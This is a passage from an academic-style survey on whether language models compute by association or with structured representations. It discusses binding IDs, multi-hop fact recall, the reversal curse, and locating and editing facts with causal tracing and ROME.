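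The objection that Gottlieb and colleagues raise against electrodes therefore applies to training as well. A network's weights could implement the rule about the weather and the wax apple perfectly, for any content. Enough further training on bad arguments, or on ratings from people who disliked its conclusions, would still destroy the rule, while conversation would leave the weights unchanged. All four methods would affect this network as they affect a language model, so the argument implies that the network is probably associative, even though it was built to infer.

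Gottlieb and colleagues say that their test provides evidence of association, not a definition of it, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give a similar warning about tests of this kind. But if training changes rules as well as it changes links, the fact that training changes a model isn't evidence that the model has links. This seems a more serious problem for the argument than anything about chatting, because the effect of training is the argument's main positive evidence.

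### What mathematical proofs show

Another challenge to the thesis comes from what models can do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that language models are increasingly good at advanced competition mathematics, including problems that require valid step-by-step proofs.

If a model proves something that nobody has proved before, it can't have recalled the proof from its training data. Association also doesn't preserve truth, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum note. The thought of salt on the table leads to the thought of pepper even when there is salt and no pepper. A proof fails if even one step goes from something true to something false in this way.

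In discussing chess and writing code, Gottlieb and colleagues give a general reply to arguments from capabilities. They argue that a capacity can involve inference even if the person using it makes none. For example, the visual system has to work out what is there from ambiguous light, which many scientists call inference, but the person sees the object without inferring anything. Similarly, parts of a model might infer while the model's own transitions from thought to thought remain associative.

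The reply blocks the quick argument that a model must make inferences because it produces valid proofs. Checking a proof tests only the finished text, and a system might reach a valid proof by generating many associative guesses and discarding the bad ones. But the comparison with vision is less convincing for a proof than for chess. People can't report the steps by which their visual systems interpret light, whereas a model writes out the steps of its proof, and each written step becomes part of the input for the next. If any transitions belong to the model as a whole, the ones between these written steps are good candidates.

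The reply also weakens the case for describing a model's mechanism as an associative memory. If some parts of the model make inferences, that description leaves them out, even if Gottlieb and colleagues are right that the model thinks only by association.

### Whether there is a sharp line

All of this assumes that association and inference are different kinds of process, which Buckner has long doubted. *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'* (2011) describes a crisis in the study of animal minds. Researchers had traditionally accepted a cognitive explanation only after ruling out an associative one, but newer psychological models seemed to meet the existing criteria for both.

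In 2019 Buckner proposed that inference, in its simplest form, is a refined kind of association. The main example, retold by Gottlieb and colleagues, is about lions hunting giraffes. Lions rarely do this, because a giraffe's kicks are dangerous, but some lions in the Selous Game Reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness compares the present scene with past ones, judges that it is of the same type, and acts. She uses no sentence-like thoughts or formal rules, but she responds flexibly, treating the same animal as dangerous in one setting and as food in another. Buckner counts this as inference. Her judgment can also be wrong, for instance if the sand is slightly too shallow to hold the giraffe.

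If Buckner is right, a model whose transitions rest on learned similarity may still make inferences. Gottlieb and colleagues answer that their argument doesn't need a perfectly sharp line, as long as every real method of changing a model is a form of extinction or counterconditioning. This doesn't fully answer Buckner, because the lioness's judgement also comes from experience and bad experiences could presumably change it, yet he counts it as an inference.

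Millière and Buckner suggest that it is more useful to ask whether a process depends on the particular content it handles. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on the content, while the rule about the weather and the wax apple doesn't. They also warn against assuming that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. Gottlieb and colleagues explicitly avoid that mistake, but they too infer what a model does from how training changes it, whereas Millière and Buckner recommend examining the trained model itself.

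The behavioural evidence in their survey is mixed. Models that solve advanced mathematics problems can still wrongly answer variations on the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Much of the evidence for such failures dates from 2023 and 2024, so it concerns models much weaker than today's. People make related mistakes. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable, and a 2024 study by Lampinen and colleagues found the same tendency in language models. If this tendency showed that models think only by association, it would show the same about people.

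Millière and Buckner are also cautious about the reasoning that newer models write out before they answer. Training models to do this improves performance on reasoning tasks and lets them solve problems that take many steps. But in some experiments, whether the written reasoning was valid had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was correct. Some models even did better after training on nonsensical reasoning. The written steps are therefore not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer.

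Whether the argument succeeds depends on what reasoning requires. If it requires a subject who takes the premises to support the conclusion, the case that language models reason is weak. If it requires only transitions that follow the structure of the representations, there is growing evidence that transformers can reason at least in principle, some of it from experiments on binding. Models trained on ordinary text may combine association with this kind of structured reasoning. G. Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can form a circuit that solves syllogisms regardless of content, but that world knowledge encoded in the model can override the circuit when a valid conclusion conflicts with that knowledge.

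## The case that models compute with structured representations

The circuit that G. Kim and colleagues reported applies the same rule whatever a syllogism is about. Some researchers think mechanisms like this produce much of a language model's behavior. In their view, a model builds representations out of parts, such as a name and a role, and its next step depends on how those parts are combined. They argue that a model couldn't do this by association alone.

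### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

The classic version of the argument comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They criticised connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted links. They held that links can't serve as a general rule because a network's nodes have no parts. A node labelled "A and B" may have a link to a node labelled "A", so that activating the first activates the second and the network seems to infer A. But the first node doesn't contain the second, and the labels are only for the reader, since the network would behave the same under any others.

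The same problem arises in representing who did what to whom. If a network represents a thought by activating the nodes for "John", "loves" and "Mary", its state is the same whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. Using separate nodes for each role, such as "John as subject" and "Mary as object", solves this for one sentence but not for two at once. A network representing that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would activate the same six nodes as one representing that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, because the node "Mary as object" doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated. A designer could add a node for each complete role, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", but the network would then need about as many nodes as the language has sentences.

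Fodor and Pylyshyn also pointed out that the nodes "Mary as object" and "Mary as subject" share only part of a label. A network could therefore have the nodes for John loving Mary but lack those for Mary loving John. By contrast, they argued, any person who can think one of these thoughts can think the other.

They accepted that a network can run a program that follows formal rules, but they would then regard the network as the hardware and explain the thinking by the program's structured sentences. The question for language models is therefore whether training has produced a program of this kind, since nobody designs one in. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) note in *From Frege to ChatGPT* that standard deep networks have no built-in means of binding variables or combining parts into wholes.

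Russin and colleagues also describe a test that the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in the 1980s. It involves two speakers of a language with ten names and ten predicates, and therefore 100 sentences. One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, and the other has learned the 20 words and how to combine them. Both understand all 100 sentences. To tell them apart, Evans would teach each speaker a sentence with a new name and see whether they understand the same name with a different predicate. A version of this test occurs whenever a prompt introduces someone new to a language model.

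### Binding IDs

Suppose a prompt says "Laura is a physicist. Greg is a nurse." If a model represented it only as a collection of active concepts, it would add up four vectors:

$$e_{\text{Laura}}+e_{\text{physicist}}+e_{\text{Greg}}+e_{\text{nurse}}$$

The sum would be the same if Laura were the nurse. The model could therefore only guess Laura's job, and it might do worse than chance if its training text associates women's names with nursing.

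Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that models solve this problem with binding IDs, which are abstract vectors that mark which tokens belong together. In simplified form, the model adds one mark, $b_1$, to the hidden states for Laura and her job, and another, $b_2$, to those for Greg and his:

$$e_{\text{Laura}}+b_1,\quad e_{\text{physicist}}+b_1,\quad e_{\text{Greg}}+b_2,\quad e_{\text{nurse}}+b_2$$

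Each person has the same mark as their job, and the model retrieves Laura's job by matching her mark. The marks carry no information about people or jobs, so the same two marks would work for any pair of names. If this is right, swapping the marks on the two jobs, and changing nothing else, should make the model answer that Laura is a nurse.

Feng summarised the results for a 2025 symposium, which Leshinskaya and Webb describe in *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks*. Causal interventions on hidden states showed that every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families used binding IDs. The researchers also built a decoder that uses the binding IDs to produce propositions such as WorksAs(Laura, physicist). They trained it only on simple template sentences, but it also worked on contexts rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. The binding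 IDs therefore don't seem to depend much on how a text is worded.

This largely answers the 1988 objection. The network represents Laura with the same vector whatever her job is and uses a separate vector to record what she is paired with, so it doesn't need a new node for each combination.

### Position, name and pointer

A test with only two people and two jobs is easy. Later researchers concluded that models find the right item by its position, for example by looking up the second person's job. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested this on longer lists in *Mixing Mechanisms* and found two further mechanisms.

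In one of their examples, the prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers run the model on the second prompt and copy the hidden state of its last token into the run on the first prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer. What the model then says depends on what the copied state contained:

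| Mechanism | Content of the copied state | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "whatever goes with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | nothing the model uses to retrieve | tea |

With 20 groups of three items each, the positional mechanism dominated in Gemma 2 2B only near the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the answers. Many other answers came from groups close to the expected one, as though the model had only an approximate position for it.

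The order of items within a group determined which of the other two mechanisms made up for this. When the answer was the last item in the group, the model relied mostly on the lexical mechanism, and when it was the first, mostly on the reflexive one. For the middle item it used both. The order matters because attention draws only on earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the hidden state of "tea" can include information about Tim, but the hidden state of "Tim" can't include information about tea. So a model can't find out who loves tea by searching for a name marked with "tea". It must first get a pointer to "Tim" some other way, and then follow it.

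Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the hidden state held a pointer to "pie" or the answer itself. They changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod. Copying the hidden state at the same layer no longer made the model give the second prompt's answer, as expected if the state held a pointer, because the first prompt didn't mention cod. Copying it one layer later did make the model output "cod", because by then the model had already retrieved the answer.

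The researchers combined the mechanisms into a formula for the score of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,N(i;\,i_P,\sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i=i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i=i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is a bell curve that is wider for groups in the middle of the list. The weights $w_{\text{lex}}$ and $w_{\text{ref}}$ also vary with the group. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's output probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only exact position reached 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely.

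Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten tasks. When they inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became even vaguer in the first half of the list. They suggest this may be why language models often overlook information in the middle of long prompts.

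### Whether a pointer is an association

A proponent of the associative view can reply that all three mechanisms retrieve by content. The lexical mechanism is recall from a cue, with Ann as the key and ale as the value. Position can also be part of a key. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reports that attention heads match queries with keys using one set of directions for the order of the groups and another for the identity of the item. Altering either set shifted some of a head's attention to a different group, and altering both shifted most of it.

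Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection also applies less to key-value storage than to bare links between concepts. A matrix memory that stores Laura with "physicist" and Greg with "nurse" contains

$$W = e_{\text{physicist}}\,e_{\text{Laura}}^\top + e_{\text{nurse}}\,e_{\text{Greg}}^\top$$

Swapping the jobs changes the matrix but not the plain sum of the four vectors. To distinguish John loving Mary from Mary loving John, the memory can use a key that combines a person with a role, such as "the one John loves".

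This reply seems right about the mechanism, but it implies much of the structured view. A binding ID or a position is unrelated to the meaning of the items it marks. The model assigns it for one prompt, can assign it to a name that was not in the training data, and uses it to find another item. A variable in a computer program has the same function. Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that links in a connectionist network are not pointers and mean only something like "sends activation to".

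The models' errors, however, look associative. A model retrieving the tenth entry in a list sometimes returns the ninth or eleventh. An associative memory would make the same mistake if neighbouring positions had similar keys, whereas a program indexing the list would not. Models thus seem to have something that works like a pointer but becomes imprecise when a list has many entries, as one would expect if they implement it with similarity matching.

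### Where binding comes from

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found that binding depends more on the training data than on the transformer's design, in which attention matches queries with keys. They trained small networks to complete patterns. The network saw three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, such as "dog cup cup", and then had to complete a new pair in the same way. After "dog cup cup", for example, the correct completion of "hat pen" is "pen".

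In 2025 Yang and colleagues found that large language models solve such puzzles with three kinds of attention head. The first kind replaces tokens with abstract roles (here A and B), the second continues the pattern of roles, and the third turns the predicted role back into a token. The second kind resembles the induction heads described earlier but operates on roles. Li and Webb's transformers developed the first kind but applied the rule by a different method.

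To test whether a network used roles, researchers subtracted the average hidden state for role A from the hidden state of the third token and added the average for role B, or the reverse. If the network relied on roles, it should then switch to the answer that the other pattern requires. With 200 training examples it almost never switched, and with 100,000 it always did. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, 5% of answers switched when there were two patterns to learn and 95% when there were ten.

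Li and Webb also trained networks on data in which half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B. These networks could do the task by learning which role went with each token, and they scored near the maximum on ordinary test problems. But their answers almost never switched, and those with a vocabulary of 100 tokens also failed when the researchers reversed the tokens' roles. High accuracy therefore didn't show whether a network was using association or structure, and only a test in which the two would produce different answers could show that.

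The same signs of abstract roles appeared in transformers that used one matrix for queries, keys and values, and in feed-forward networks with no attention. Data diversity also determined whether networks developed binding IDs in a second task. These networks are tiny and the tasks artificial, but the results suggest that varied data leads networks to learn structured representations because memorised associations stop working. The results are also a reason not to infer too much from the match between attention and associative memory, since networks without attention can learn the same kind of solution.

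### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Binding concerns facts in the prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, combines facts from its weights. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly answered "Austin". It might have done this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

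The researchers used a transcoder, a sparse imitation of the feed-forward layers, with 30 million features. They traced which features influenced which others on this prompt and grouped features with related meanings. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and capital-naming groups together promoted "Austin".

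Lindsey and colleagues checked this diagram by intervening in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-naming ones, and Claude named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the capital-naming features made it complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They also suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". If the answer had depended only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing the Texas features should not have produced the capital of California.

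The diagram also showed that Claude used a more direct route to "Austin" alongside the two-step process. When the researchers replaced Texas with something that wasn't a US state, they sometimes had to activate its features more strongly, which suggests that the second step worked most readily for states. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how attention brings Texas and "capital" together.

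Defenders of the associative view can reply that Claude recalled twice. "Dallas" was the cue for Texas, and Texas combined with "capital" was the cue for Austin. Neither the experiment nor the diagram rules this out. But the two accounts imply different results for other facts. A model with a general ability to combine facts should be able to combine any two it knows, whereas a model that chains recalls will fail wherever the result of the first recall is not a usable cue for the second.

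### When two-step recall fails

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can combine separately learned facts. They invented the facts so that no model could have memorised the answers. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on statements such as that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. Most of the training data concerned 450 such triples of person, spouse and city, for which the models also saw the combined question and its answer. The test used 243 other triples, for which the models had seen only the separate facts.

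The models recalled the separate facts perfectly, and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the intermediate step. Without it, they did no better than chance. One possible reason is that a model processes its layers in order, so if Hay's birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the model has already passed the birthplace by the time it recalls Hay. But if facts were spread randomly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have done better than chance. The models still failed when Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into earlier layers and the second facts into later ones.

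The result was different when one of the facts was real. After Llama learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. It averaged about 20% accuracy on such questions, compared with about 65% on the real facts alone. It could also combine invented facts if they appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues suggest that models learn "Hay" as an output when they learn about Russ's marriage and as an input when they learn about Hay's birthplace, and that the two representations don't match. Writing "Hay" down turns the output into an input. But they couldn't explain why a single real fact made such a difference.

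Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a mismatch of this kind inside small transformers. They trained an eight-layer model on many single facts and on two-step questions built from some of them. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had been the second step of a training question. If that fact had appeared in training only by itself, the model always failed, however long they trained it. For single facts, the lower layers found the answer, so the upper layers learned only to pass it on. Two-step questions required the upper layers to look up the second fact, which they had never learned to do for facts trained only by themselves.

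Zhang and colleagues solved this by having the model run the same layers twice, so the layers that look up the first fact can also look up the second. But looping alone may not be enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built a different set of facts and tested both a standard and a looped transformer on it. Both models failed almost every question whose intermediate entity was missing from the two-step training examples. Zhang and Chen then designed looped models that convert the intermediate entity back into a token embedding before the second pass. Two of the three versions were almost perfect when trained only on the answers. When they trained such a model to predict every token, as developers train language models, its accuracy on these questions rose and then fell, although it could still recall both facts.

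These failures are hard to reconcile with a general process that combines any two known facts. They fit a chain of recalls well, since an associative memory can't respond to a cue in a form it hasn't learned. Training can extend the chain, but Yao, Du and colleagues found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the amount of training data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers needed grows linearly.

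Results on real facts vary with the type of intermediate answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. The best models answered 80% of the remaining questions correctly when the intermediate answer was a country, but 5% when it was a year.

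The newest models have gone much further. In September 2026 Subramani gave two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, 24 home-made questions to answer without any written reasoning. Several asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one whose name is on the airport that serves a certain city, which the questions described in more and more roundabout ways:

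| Description of the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps when at least one requires a fairly rare fact, compared with two or three for Sol. The trial was informal, and Astra may have skipped steps in some questions. Still, researchers can no longer treat failure at two-step recall as a basic limit of language models.

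In the last two rows, having to recall that Einstein was born in Ulm cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%, even though the fact is very well known. The number of steps therefore seems to matter, as well as whether the model knows the facts. Subramani suspects that Astra does so well because it runs its layers more than once, which would fit the results of Zhang and colleagues. But Raschka treats Astra's looped design as a rumour, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

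### Facts that work in one direction

Suppose a model learns from its training data that Zorvan Pell wrote *The Glass Harbour*. It can give the title when asked what Pell wrote, but may be unable to name Pell when asked who wrote the book. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023, because a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A".

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the slogan is a little misleading. "A dog is an animal" doesn't imply that an animal is a dog, so a model that reversed every statement would often be wrong. A proper test uses a relation with a valid inverse, such as "wrote" and "was written by".

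Balesni and colleagues list reports of the effect in models trained on natural text, models trained on large synthetic datasets, and models that learned invented facts through fine-tuning.

Key-value storage predicts this. If a matrix memory stores Pell as the key $k$ and the book as the value $v$, then $W = v k^\top$. With vectors of length one,

$$Wk = v, \qquad Wv = (k\cdot v)\,v$$

Cueing the matrix with the author returns the book, but cueing it with the book returns at most a faint copy of the book and never the author. Multiplying by the transpose $W^\top$ would recover the author, but a model applies its weights in one direction only, so it needs to store a second pair with the book as the cue.

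Other associative descriptions fit the reversal curse less well. A Hopfield network that stored the author and the book as parts of one pattern could restore either from the other, because the connections between its units are symmetric. A semantic network with undirected links would also allow recall in both directions. The reversal curse is therefore evidence for one kind of associative memory, hetero-association with one-way links.

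It is also a problem for the idea that models store facts as structured propositions. If a model stored a proposition containing Pell, the book and the relation between them, a general lookup process should be able to retrieve either one from the other. But the idea could still be right if the difficulty is in finding the proposition. A telephone directory, for example, lists each name with its number but is hard to search by number.

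Recent work supports this narrower reading. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested whether models fail because they don't understand that one relation is the inverse of another or because they learn text from left to right. The models understood inverse relations, and their failures came from the order of the training text. When the training data presented facts in both orders, accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical. Diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, are also less sensitive to the order. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for ordinary models.

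The reversal curse thus reflects what left-to-right training rewards. Any system that learned only to predict the book from the author could fail to predict the author from the book, whether or not it used key-value storage.

Models use facts in the prompt much more flexibly than facts learned in training. After reading that Ann loves pie, the models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied could say both what Ann loves and who loves pie, though they used different mechanisms. Llama could also combine two invented facts when both were in the prompt, but not when it had learned them from separate training documents. So the case for structured representations is strongest for facts in the prompt, while the best evidence for one-way associations comes from facts learned in training. The Dallas experiment is an exception, but it used very familiar facts that training text probably mentions together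 in many forms.

### Structures within structures

The binding experiments used flat lists, such as people and the foods they love. Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with a harder case, in which a thought contains other thoughts. "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" and "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary" contain the same two smaller thoughts, with the same people in the same roles. To tell the sentences apart, a model has to treat each smaller thought as a unit and give it a role in the larger one, as cause or effect. Marking John and Mary as the first group and Bill and Sally as the second doesn't record which thought is the cause.

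A model might mark whole clauses the way it marks names, and then mark groups of clauses, but neither the binding ID experiments nor the work on three mechanisms tested this. Language models must handle such nesting somehow, because they write proofs and computer programs in which it goes many levels deep. An associative account would have to explain how a memory forms a key for a whole clause and keeps that key distinct from the keys for similar clauses. The structured account has much the same problem, because "structured representation" describes what the model achieves, not how its layers build the structure.

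## Whether single facts can be located and edited

If a language model stores facts as key-value pairs, an engineer should be able to find the pair for one fact and change its value without affecting the others. If each hidden unit of a feed-forward layer holds its own pair, the engineer would find and change a few units. If one matrix holds many pairs added together, the engineer would add a suitable outer product to the matrix.

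Damai Dai and colleagues took the first approach in 2021. They searched for the hidden units that most influenced the probability of a correct answer, and argued that a fact depends on just two to five "knowledge neurons". In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) use "knowledge neuron thesis" for the broader idea that models recall facts from feed-forward weights as if from a key-value memory, so that changing those weights changes the facts. The second approach produced the result that did most to popularize this idea.

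### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find which parts of a model matter for recalling a fact. It uses three kinds of run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every hidden state.
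2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved hidden state, at a chosen token and layer, and let the model continue from there.

The effect of that hidden state is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of the correct answer:

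$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what the feed-forward layers contributed at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

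Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve a subject's properties when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

To test this, they tried to change a fact by editing one matrix. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of one middle feed-forward layer as an outer-product memory. Their best-known example moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The method has three steps:

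1. **Find the key.** The researchers run the model on 50 short random texts followed by "Eiffel Tower". The key $k_*$ is the average activation of the layer's hidden units at the last token of the name.
2. **Find the value.** Without changing any weights, they search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". The search penalises vectors that change how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that it remains a tower.
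3. **Write the pair into the matrix.** They replace the matrix $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ records how the layer's keys overlap in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Of all the matrices that do this, $\hat W$ has the smallest total squared error on the pairs already stored. For any other key $k$, the output becomes

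$$\hat W k = Wk + r\,(v_*-Wk_*),\qquad r=\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

If $r$ is 0 for the Colosseum, its output stays the same. If $r$ is 0.1 for the Louvre, its output moves in the same direction as the Eiffel Tower's, but only a tenth as far.

Meng and colleagues show on the project's web page that the edit also changed the model's responses to prompts other than the sentence used to make it. The model treated the tower as being in Rome when given a prompt about travelling there from Berlin, and it suggested places in Rome when asked about nearby sights.

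For a larger test, they built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, rewordings of it, and prompts about similar subjects that the edit should leave alone. These are some of the results for GPT-2 XL, as percentages of cases:

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when reworded | Keeps the old answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
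| Training one layer on the new statement | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three. The test is lenient, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, the same location causal tracing had identified. This seemed to confirm that the model stores facts there.

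### Whether tracing predicts where edits work

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made it separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. (MEMIT can change many facts at once, and spreads each change over several layers.) If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, edits should work better in layers where tracing finds a larger effect.

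The tracing effect did not predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five versions of the editing task. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain. Tracing still never explained more than a further 3.2%.

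"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) concludes that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing finds where information about the answer appears while the model runs, whereas editing finds where a change can alter the answer. A change in one layer might override what several other layers contribute. Tracing did help identify the right token, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens.

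### The same methods applied to grammar

Niu and colleagues applied the knowledge neuron method to the grammatical rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. In BERT, they found two hidden units, one for singular and one for plural. They found the plural unit for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun, and setting it to zero also made other plural expressions, such as "several", less likely.

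It also made "scattered" less likely, though "scattered rioting" is grammatical. "Scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, so the unit seems to track which words occur together as much as the grammatical rule. Changing the units changed the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect form in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which knowledge neuron edits to facts succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time.

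Finding grammar in feed-forward weights doesn't show that facts are absent, since a memory could hold both, but it does mean that the method can't distinguish knowledge of the world from a habit of wording. A more direct problem comes from *Darkness Visible* (2026), which repeated Dai's search in a GPT-style model on 20 prompts with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". The same eight units were among the 20 most influential for nearly every prompt, though units that store particular facts should differ from one fact to another. Setting each prompt's top 20 units to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The paper compares these units to a highway sign, which affects where drivers go but doesn't contain the destinations. It leaves open whether the same is true of BERT, the model Dai and colleagues studied.

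Niu and colleagues also tested ROME on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, where it nearly always changed the targeted statement. After one edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that a person with a toothache should see a lawyer, but still wrote that a person with "tooth pain" should see a dentist. After another, it gave Rome as the capital of Canada but completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". ROME scored much lower on synonyms and reversed relations than on the edited statements. Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

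These failures count against the idea that ROME changes a proposition, but they are much less of a problem for the associative view. ROME takes its key from the hidden state at the end of "toothache", and "tooth pain" may produce a different key. The reversal curse also suggests that associations are one-way, so each direction has to be stored separately. Meng and colleagues had already noted that with ROME, changing the landmark associated with Seattle and changing the city associated with the Space Needle take two edits.

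### Consequences that don't follow

Editing the location a model gives for a landmark should also change the facts that depend on that location. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these changes ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. They counted only edits that had succeeded, and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

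In one of their examples, the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. These are four of the six kinds of test, with ROME's average accuracy on GPT-2:

| What the test checks | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Nicholas is now Prince's brother, so Prince is his | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's | 37.9% |
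| Questions that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Nicholas | 37.7% |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same as before | 37.6% |

The other two tests check whether the edit also applies to the name "Prince Roger Nelson" and whether the model still knows about Prince's existing sister. Edits carried over to other names for the subject at least 86.8% of the time, which contrasts with Niu and colleagues' results for synonyms. Alternative names often share words with the original, which may help edits carry over. Averaged over all six tests, the editing methods scored between 38% and 66%.

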